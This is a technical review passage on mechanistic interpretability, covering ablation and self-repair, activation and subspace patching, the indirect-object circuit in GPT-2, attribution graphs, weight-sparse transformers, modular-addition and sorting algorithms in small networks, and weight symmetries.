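Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of two activations, and on some prompt a = b = 1, so the output is 1. Setting either activation to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 makes it 0. Someone who ablated one activation at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the entire output.

Patching in the opposite direction catches the problem. Start from a corrupted run in which a = b = 0 and restore one part:

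| Output | Remove one part from a working run | Restore one part in a broken run |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b), where either part is enough | stays at 1 | rises to 1 |
| min(a, b), where both parts are needed | falls to 0 | stays at 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with OR and AND gates. Removing a part tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, so neither result implies the other.

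Real models contain something close to max(a, b). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, prefers "Mary". Three attention heads called name movers contribute much of the signal for "Mary" in the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the margin of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated for the loss. Removing those as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each head alone.

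Their method for finding backups measures each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the max example, b's effect grows from 0 to 1 when a is removed. The ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

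McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw the same thing in *The Hydra Effect*, using factual prompts and a model with 7 billion weights. When they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. The model was trained without dropout, which switches parts off at random during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the paper's estimate that compensation makes up about 70% of the lost contribution, which makes an important head look less than a third as important as it is.

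Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this effect on ordinary text, one head at a time, in several model families. A head's direct effect (DE) is its own term in the sum that makes up the correct token's score. If nothing later in the network reacted, removing the head would change the score by exactly that much. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

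If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct answer's score, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, its self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it varied so much from token to token that they doubted a single mechanism could explain it. On some tokens, removing the head even raised the correct answer's score.

Part of the effect needs no backup at all. The last normalization divides the stream by its overall size, S. A head with a useful output often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shrinks the stream to S′ and every remaining contribution counts for more:

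Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the score is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalization. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, active compensation, meaning changes in the remaining heads and feed-forward blocks, supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

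### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "backup" parts are already active in the intact model, where they counteract the part that the researcher removes, rather than waiting for it to fail. If a component adds 1 to the answer's score and a later neuron always subtracts 0.4 times whatever that component adds, their combined contribution is 0.6. Removing the component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.6 rather than 1. It looks as if another part started contributing 0.4 after the removal, but the neuron followed the same rule throughout.

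An ordinary ablation can't tell these stories apart, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the component's signal gradually, on a scale λ. At λ = 1 it has its normal value for a true statement, say. At 0 it lies midway between its values for the true statement and a matching false one, and at −1 it has the value for the false one. A part that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump. They found straight lines:

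E(λ) = own + γλ

E is how much the later part contributes to the right verdict, "own" is its contribution at λ = 0, and γ is a fixed slope, which is negative for a counterweight. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, 68 of the 81 later parts tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the response at two intermediate values fairly well, which shows that the response is smooth, though other smooth curves might fit too. The selection also favoured parts that write words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about neurons in general.

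The backup and counterweight accounts can describe the same part. A part with own = 0.4 and γ = −0.4 contributes nothing at λ = 1 and 0.4 at λ = 0. Gong and colleagues would call it a dormant backup, and Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight. In GPT-2 small, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that the λ experiment could reach changed linearly with λ, and all seven heads were counterweights. The disagreement about normalization is harder to settle because the studies used different kinds of text. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked on true-or-false questions, while Rushing and Nanda reported 30% on ordinary text.

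A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, just as it was in amnesic probing. A positive result needs a comparison. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends using matched control heads, prompts that were not used to choose the head, and a measure that is not already near its maximum or minimum. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, compares ablation with a random change of the same size at the same place to see how much of the effect any disturbance would cause.

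### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues used patching to look for stored facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered correctly, and then restored activations from the clean run a few at a time. Among the feed-forward blocks, restoring those in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token was most effective at recovering the answer. They then made the model give a new, false answer by changing the weights of one such block, and many readers took this as confirmation that the fact was stored there.

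A successful edit at one layer doesn't show that edits work better where the patching effect is stronger, or that other layers would work less well. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited facts at many layers and found that the size of a layer's patching effect barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Edits often succeeded in layers that patching had not identified.

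This result is consistent with the patching results. Patching shows that information about the subject passes through a layer, whereas editing needs a layer from which new information can reach the output. A network where every block adds to a shared stream has many such layers.

Zhang and Nanda later repeated the search in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject with another landmark instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Across their settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did, though replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, but they don't claim that the noise results are illusions. In 2024, Guo and colleagues reported in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that a finer analysis did help with editing. They targeted the components that look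 up a fact about the subject, and their edits held up better when the question changed form than edits guided by patching the output. The 2023 finding is therefore stronger evidence against using one kind of patching to choose a layer than against localization in general.

### A patch that opens a dormant path

Patching a whole component copies everything that component computed. To test one property, researchers may copy only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, often the one they found to have the largest effect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this search can find a direction that changes the output as expected, but only by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

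A network of the kind they describe has an input x, either 1 or −1, and three hidden activations:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and it gets there through h₃. The activation h₁ carries the same information, but nothing reads it. Changes to h₂ would affect the output, but it is always 0. Now run the network on x = 1 and copy in, from a run on x = −1, only the part of the activations along (1, 1, 0):

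| What the researcher copies from the other run | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The part along (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

Copying activations along the combined direction flips the output completely. The difference between the two runs comes from h₁ and reaches the output through h₂, while h₃, the path the network really uses, is unchanged. A researcher who saw only the last row would report that (1, 1, 0) represents x.

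They found directions like this in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task and in factual recall. They also connected the problem to fact editing. When an edit works in a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact, the reason may be that it opens a similar dormant route. They didn't reject subspace patching, and showed a case where earlier circuit work supported the direction that patching found.

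In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s 'Interpretability Illusion' Arguments* that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because explanations that everyone would consider good could also satisfy it. They attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The arithmetic of the small example isn't in dispute, but the two groups disagree about how often trained models behave like it and whether the definition can identify those cases. A researcher can at least check whether the effect survives after removing the part of the direction that has no downstream effect. In the small example, only h₂ remains, and copying it changes nothing.

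### The circuit that chooses a name

The Mary-and-John prompt is the classic case in which researchers went from single components to a whole circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and identified 26 attention heads. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal that this name has occurred before.
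2. At the final "to", other heads pick up the signal and change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John".
3. The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

On 500 such sentences, Zhang and Nanda measured an average attention weight of 0.58 from the name movers to the correct name.

Patching heads one at a time wouldn't have been enough to find all this. In Zhang and Nanda's test, this method detected only one of the three name movers, as expected given self-repair. Wang and colleagues also read the heads' attention patterns and used path patching, which copies an activation into the input of one chosen later component while everything else receives the original. Path patching can test whether the duplicate signal affects the name movers through the heads in between.

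Some heads in the circuit lower the score of the right answer. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found that one of them lowers the score of a token the model is already predicting if that token appeared earlier in the text. Removing a name mover weakens the prediction of "Mary", so this head suppresses it less. The reduced suppression accounts for some of the apparent backup, and it is also a counterweight in Ahmad and colleagues' sense.

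Opposing heads complicate the usual test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside it and measures faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference, and the empty circuit has all its components ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with half the helpful heads and none of the opposing ones can also score 1. The measure also doesn't detect anything that affects both names' logits equally, so a complete circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" needn't explain why the model predicts a name at all.

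### Attribution graphs

Finding the name circuit took a lot of manual work on a small model, and the circuit is made of attention heads, whose outputs still need interpreting. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to automate more of this work by building a replacement model from learned features.

The features come from a transcoder, which has the same kind of encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, rather than to rebuild its own input, so it can replace the block. Anthropic's version is cross-layer, so a feature that reads from the residual stream in layer 5 can also help predict the outputs of later blocks. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a feature that persists through ten layers might appear as a chain of ten separate features.

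The replacement model imitates the original only roughly. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term at each layer and token, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there, and fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt.

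Fixing those values also makes the connections simple. With no attention weights left to compute, everything between two features is addition and multiplication by constants, so the input to a feature is a sum:

input to feature t = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ + contributions from embeddings and errors + a constant

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the fixed strength of its connection to t. Each product aₛwₛₜ becomes an arrow in the attribution graph. Software removes the weak arrows, and researchers group the features that remain by meaning.

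*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California in the original model, its answer changed to "Sacramento".

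That last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer in a different way. The graph also omits some of the computation by design. Its error terms are unexplained numbers, so the more of the input they supply, the less the graph explains. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head as having one unit that determines where it attends and another that determines what it passes on. Anthropic's original graphs hold the attention weights fixed, so they trace only what the head passes on. For the name circuit, such a graph would show "Mary" moving to the output but leave out the interesting part, which is why the name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John".

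Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that their published examples are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is hard to compare with anything else because it is a judgement by the people who built the method, but it does indicate how often the method works, which most collections of circuits don't. Transcoders may not be necessary, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits can be built about as well from a model's own neurons.

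### Training a model to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained new models in which almost all of the weights were zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

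The models learned to predict Python code. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers replaced as many units as they could with their average values while keeping performance on the task above a set level. For one task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the circuit is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

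Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general performance. But a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because current hardware is poor at multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros. Making the sparse models larger improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is well below the size of GPT-2 small.

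The quotation-mark circuit explains only how the sparse model closes strings, and an ordinary model with the same behaviour may do it another way. The researchers trained "bridges" that translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one, so that changes to the sparse model carry over, but they describe the results as preliminary.

### Whether one task has one circuit

Circuit studies usually average over a few hundred similar prompts and present the result as the mechanism for the task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether this is reasonable, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

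The first experiment deliberately mixed addition with entity binding, such as recalling that the key is in box D. In Llama, a circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, so the tasks needed different parts of the model. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both of the circuits found on the separate tasks, 15% only to the addition circuit, and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness while combining two mechanisms.

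Next they varied the prompts within a task, for example by using three people instead of two, or by asking about a different box. For each pair of variants, they tested whether a circuit found on one remained faithful on the other:

| Result | Pairs of variants |
|---|---|
| Works in both directions | 43 |
| Works in one direction only | 86 |
| Works in neither | 7 |
| Total | 136 |

In Qwen, a circuit found using questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

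The seven pairs that transferred neither way are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. In the 86 pairs that transferred only one way, the harder variant could be using everything the easier one does and more. Circuit overlap doesn't settle this, because the median was 0.55 for one-way pairs, 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Each circuit also included only the top 5% of connections, ranked by a fast approximation to patching, so some failures may come from connections that the cutoff excluded.

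Yang and colleagues found much more sharing. They wanted to explain why Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms could differ by a factor of four depending on how the question was posed. They compared instructions, such as "The antonym of push is", with lists of examples, and used the logit lens to look for heads whose outputs decoded to words describing the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were common to both styles of prompt.

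The rule for counting a head was lenient, requiring only one relevant word among its top ten in at least a tenth of the prompts. The patching results are stronger evidence. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over prompts in one style and copied them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", with no mention of capitals. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whichever style the outputs came from, but outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, didn't have the same effect. Amplifying the heads also corrected some of the model's wrong answers. Across 17 tasks, the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, so they leave most of the performance on some tasks unexplained.

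The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Yang and colleagues kept the problem the same and changed how the prompt presented it, while Rai and colleagues mostly changed the problem. A model might represent "find the item in this box" the same way every time and still use different heads to retrieve the first item and the eighth. Yang and colleagues also examined one step that many prompts share, whereas a circuit's faithfulness depends on every step.

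### Evidence of use and evidence of mechanism

A well-controlled intervention can prove that a component affects the answer on the prompts tested. If copying an activation from the clean run restores the right answer, that activation was enough to change the result, given everything else in the run. The heads that Yang and colleagues identified meet this standard for many prompts. The patching doesn't show the earlier step, before those heads indicate the task, in which the model infers from a list of examples that it should give antonyms.

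Ordinary patching can leave the order of the parts uncertain. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements it can't tell apart. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the result. In both, changing either component alters the answer. Path patching can separate them by testing for a direct connection from A to the output, but the number of possible paths grows quickly, and the researcher must already have chosen the right units for each test. Different circuits may also reproduce the same behaviour about equally well, and no single successful intervention can rule that out.

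## Small networks whose algorithms can be worked out

Researchers can more easily work out which mechanism a network uses when they already know how to solve its task, so some train tiny networks on arithmetic or sorting. The known algorithms give them specific candidates to test, but don't show which one the network has learned. Addition modulo 59, for example, has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so researchers can compare a proposed mechanism with the network's output on every one. They can also train hundreds of copies and count how often each mechanism appears.

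### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 7 + 8 = 3, because 15 is 3 more than 12. If each number t is placed on a circle at 30t degrees, then 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240 degrees.

The clock method adds the angles. The total is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 3 sits at 90 degrees. A network stores points as coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so adding two angles requires multiplication:

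cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin(θa + θb) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

For 7 and 8 this gives (0, 1), the point at 90 degrees. Attention can do the multiplication because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer uses the clock method.

Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a second method, which averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both give 3, but the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. The network therefore has to give the same answer for opposite directions. All the midpoints for one answer lie on a line through the centre, and the region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name "pizza".

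Absolute values ignore sign, so they can do this reading, and a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a midpoint (x, y), one version computes

u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

and takes the direction of (u, v) as the answer:

| Inputs | Midpoint (x, y) | (u, v) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | (−0.68, −0.68) | (0, 0.97) | 90°, so 3 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.68, 0.68) | (0, 0.97) | 90°, so 3 |
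| 0 and 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.71) | 90°, so 3 |
| 1 and 7 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | none |

The formula is approximate. For 7 + 7 it gives 63 degrees, when the right answer, 2, is at 60. The bottom row shows a more serious problem. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the midpoint gets shorter as the inputs move apart, and this weakens the score of every candidate answer c:

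clock: score(c) = cos(θa + θb − θc)

pizza: score(c) = |cos((θa − θb)/2)| × cos(θa + θb − θc)

Using several circles solves this problem, because different pairs of numbers are opposite each other on different circles. A circle with frequency k puts each number at k times its original angle. One of the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues trained on addition modulo 59 had circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Two inputs that differ by 26 are almost opposite at frequency 17, where their midpoint has length 0.03. Their midpoints at frequencies 3 and 44 have lengths 0.53 and 0.34, so those two circles determine the answer when the network adds up the scores.

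The researchers tested this by deleting some of the six circles in the embedding. The network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle left and 91.4% with three. Three of the six circles each had twice the frequency of one of the others, so inputs that were nearly opposite on one circle were close together on its double-frequency partner.

### How attention and width decide between them

To find out what determines the method, Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers whose attention they could weaken by degrees:

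attention used = α × (learned attention) + (1 − α) × (all ones)

At α = 1 this is ordinary attention. At α = 0 every token gets the same weight whatever the inputs are, so attention can no longer multiply one input by the other. They also varied the network's width, the length of its residual stream vectors, from 32 to 512.

"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to tell the methods apart. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the output scores respond to a small change in either input's embedding. A pizza network adds the embeddings first, so a change to either has the same effect. In a clock network, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The cosine similarity between the two responses was 99% in the paper's example pizza network and 33% in its example clock network.

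Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference, a − b, divided by the spread over all pairs. A low value means the difference between the inputs largely determines the score, as the pizza formula predicts. The pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Because the task is small, the researchers could also check the formulas against every output score. In the pizza network, with one circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

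Networks learned the clock algorithm when attention was strong and the pizza algorithm when it was weak. Wider networks switched from pizza to clock at a higher α, and after several tries at width 1,024 the researchers obtained a pizza network with ordinary attention. They suggest that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The algorithm can also change during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

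These results cover only networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work. Most of the successful networks therefore remained unexplained, even though the task was simple.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

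*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two methods are versions of the same algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 7 + 8 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. In the range 0 to 11, the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 leave the first remainder, and 3, 7 and 11 leave the second. Only 3 leaves both, so 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12.

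A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but waves can narrow down the answer in a similar way. A neuron that is active over only part of its wave favours some answers over others, and adding the evidence from several frequencies makes one answer stand out clearly. The researchers proved that this works with a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. Trained networks also used a number of frequencies that grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus, whether they had constant attention, ordinary attention or none.

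They also found that the neurons in the first feed-forward layer nearly all received an input of the form

cos(θa + φ₁) + cos(θb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts and both angles use the neuron's own frequency. They replaced neurons with fitted curves, using more complicated formulas in later layers, and accuracy held up across a wide range of training settings.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, worked out what this formula implies for the group of neurons at one frequency. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the input becomes

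(cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza method's midpoint. They determine every neuron's input, and together they trace out a flat disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons' inputs depend on all four sines and cosines, which form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock method's sum of angles appears in neither case.

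For *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. In networks with constant or ordinary attention, most neurons had nearly equal shifts. The shifts varied widely in a design without attention that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. Their training settings differed from those in the 2023 study, which could have changed the algorithm, but they also examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. The group of neurons they plotted from it formed the same disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that both kinds of network have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like terms in later layers and the output.

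The group also compared the designs using the 2023 measurements. The numbers below are maximum mean discrepancies, which are 0 when two distributions are identical and grow as they diverge:

| Designs compared | Inputs that activate neurons most | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Constant attention and side by side | 0.20 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
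| Ordinary attention and side by side | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the two attention designs as very close on every measure. This is fair for the first two columns, but on gradient symmetricity the gap between them is more than half the gap between either one and the side-by-side design. All the differences are statistically significant, though neither of the 2023 measurements classifies every network correctly.

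The two groups agree that these networks place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies. They disagree about whether ordinary attention has already added the angles by the time the neurons receive their input. Zhong and colleagues held that attention had done so in clock networks, while the McGill group finds that it contributes only a weak version of the necessary multiplication, in a few neurons. The evidence from first-layer neurons favours the McGill group.

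They also disagree about how much two networks can differ and still count as using one algorithm, which depends partly on what the explanation is for. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that leaves the low-level implementation open. It explains why both kinds of network need several frequencies, but it doesn't by itself predict what happens when a researcher isolates a single circle. In the 2023 study, isolating one circle made the pizza network fail completely at certain differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Predicting the effects of interventions therefore still requires distinguishing the two networks.

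McCracken and colleagues also report an effect of network structure that they can't explain. A network with one hidden layer, no attention and a separate input unit for each number learns every available frequency (29 for modulus 59). Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful. Their theory shows that a handful is enough, but they don't know why either change leads the network to learn so few.

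### Two ways to sort a list

Which algorithm a network learns can matter a great deal in sorting, unlike in addition, where clock and pizza networks both give perfect answers. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to write out lists of distinct numbers in ascending order. They gave the networks no information about the positions of the numbers, because networks that rely on position tend to fail on lists longer than those in training. Most experiments used training lists of 16 numbers. The training data came in the same order every time, and only the random starting weights differed.

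All the networks the researchers analysed sorted lists of the training length perfectly. When the researchers removed the second layer's attention, some networks still sorted perfectly and the rest got almost every list wrong. Removing the first layer's attention made them all fail. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

The researchers trace the difference to the gaps between neighbouring numbers. To continue a sorted list, a network has to find the next larger number in the input. If the numbers run from 1 to 256, the average gap is about 15 in a list of 16 and about 4 in a list of 64. In a list of all 256 numbers, every gap is 1. The one-stage networks spread their attention over several nearby candidates, and later parts of the network then chose between them. This worked on typical training lists, but the networks couldn't sort a shuffled run of consecutive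 numbers, even a short one. Such lists almost never occur in training on 16 random numbers.

In the two-stage networks, the layers divided the work by gap size. Most of these networks still found the next number at a gap of 1 after the second attention was removed. The researchers also ran "hijack tests", in which they forced one layer's attention onto a chosen number and recorded how often the network then output that number. Redirecting the second layer nearly always worked, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first layer while keeping the second layer's input unchanged worked in some networks at small gaps, but lost its effect as the gap grew.

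The first layer also seems to guide the second layer's search. In another test, the current number was 250, and the researchers forced the first layer's attention onto various larger numbers. The second layer's attention usually settled between 250 and the chosen number, and moved up as that number increased, until it levelled off at about 300. This shows that the first layer can influence the search. The researchers acknowledge that it is still a hypothesis that this influence explains the success on long lists.

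Small changes to the starting weights or the width determined which solution appeared:

| What the researchers changed | Setting | Networks using both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of starting weights, first and second layer | 0.010 and 0.010 | 26% |
| | 0.010 and 0.013 | 100% |
| | 0.012 and 0.010 | 0% |
| Length of the embedding vectors | 32 | 100% |
| | 80 | 0% |

A larger range of numbers had the opposite effect to wider embeddings. Nearly all networks used one stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most used two when they went up to 512. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that networks learn to use the second layer when the task is hard relative to the first layer's capacity, and that a layer with larger starting weights develops useful structure sooner. The first suggestion fits the results for both embedding width and number range, but neither suggestion is proven.

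### From small networks to language models

A structural change can alter how a network computes an answer without affecting its accuracy. But the effect of a particular change depends heavily on the rest of the design and on the task, so conclusions drawn from one network can be wrong for another. Gatmiry and colleagues found that sorting networks with two attention heads per layer handled longer lists whichever solution they used, so the failure of one-stage sorting depended on having a single head. In four-layer networks, the division of labour by gap size didn't clearly reappear. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, one-stage networks instead did better on longer lists.

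Language models are harder to work out because nobody can test one on every possible text, or list the algorithms it might use to continue a text. Their components also serve many tasks at once, whereas each of these small networks has only one task. Kumar and colleagues found helix-like curves in larger models, which suggests that some of the geometry may carry over, but their ablations showed that a familiar shape is not enough to identify the algorithm.

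In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to move step by step from known algorithms to language models. They wanted to test whether two models solve a task in the same way without first having to explain either model. To calibrate the test, they wrote transformers by hand that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list and two counted, and they made 100 variants of each, so they knew which networks should match. The test compares the variants' activations and gives a score near 1 when it can't tell two models apart. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

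They then applied the test to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.9 billion weights. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in each family. This is weaker evidence than the calibration, because nobody wrote the language models' algorithms. Sun and Toneva made variants of these models by altering components outside the circuits that the earlier studies had identified. If those circuits are incomplete, both the test and the answers used to check it could be wrong.

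## Proofs about whether an explanation is unique

More than one circuit may pass every test. Theorists have asked when an explanation is unique, whether the standard tests could show that it is, and how hard it is to find one.

### Different weights, identical outputs

Two networks can have different weights and activations and still give the same output on every input. Suppose the residual stream is h = (3, 4) and a later block reads it with the weights w = (1, 0), so the dot product is 3. Now rotate both vectors by 90 degrees. The stream becomes (−4, 3), the weights become (0, 1), and the dot product is still 3. For any rotation R,

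(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

Rotating a whole transformer would mean rotating everything that writes to the stream (the embedding and each block's output matrix) and everything that reads from it. Every recorded entry of the stream would change, but the model's predictions would stay the same. A claim such as "entry 1 stands for spiders" could be true of one model and false of its rotated copy, but a claim about the direction a particular block reads would hold for both, because that direction rotates with the stream.

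Other parts of the network allow different changes:

| Part | What can change without affecting the output |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any rotation, if every layer uses the same one |
| A head's values | Any invertible matrix, if the head's output matrix undoes it |
| A head's queries and keys | Any invertible matrix on the queries, if another on the keys cancels it (Llama's position rotation allows fewer) |
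| Feed-forward neurons | Their order, and in some designs their scale |

Rotating the activations of feed-forward neurons before the activation function and rotating them back afterward can change the result, because the function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) counterclockwise by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

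In Llama's gated neurons, one can also flip the signs of the "up" weights and the output vector together, which changes the sign of the neuron's activation but not its contribution to the stream. So the negative sign of neuron 2,760's activations when it promotes "John" is partly a convention.

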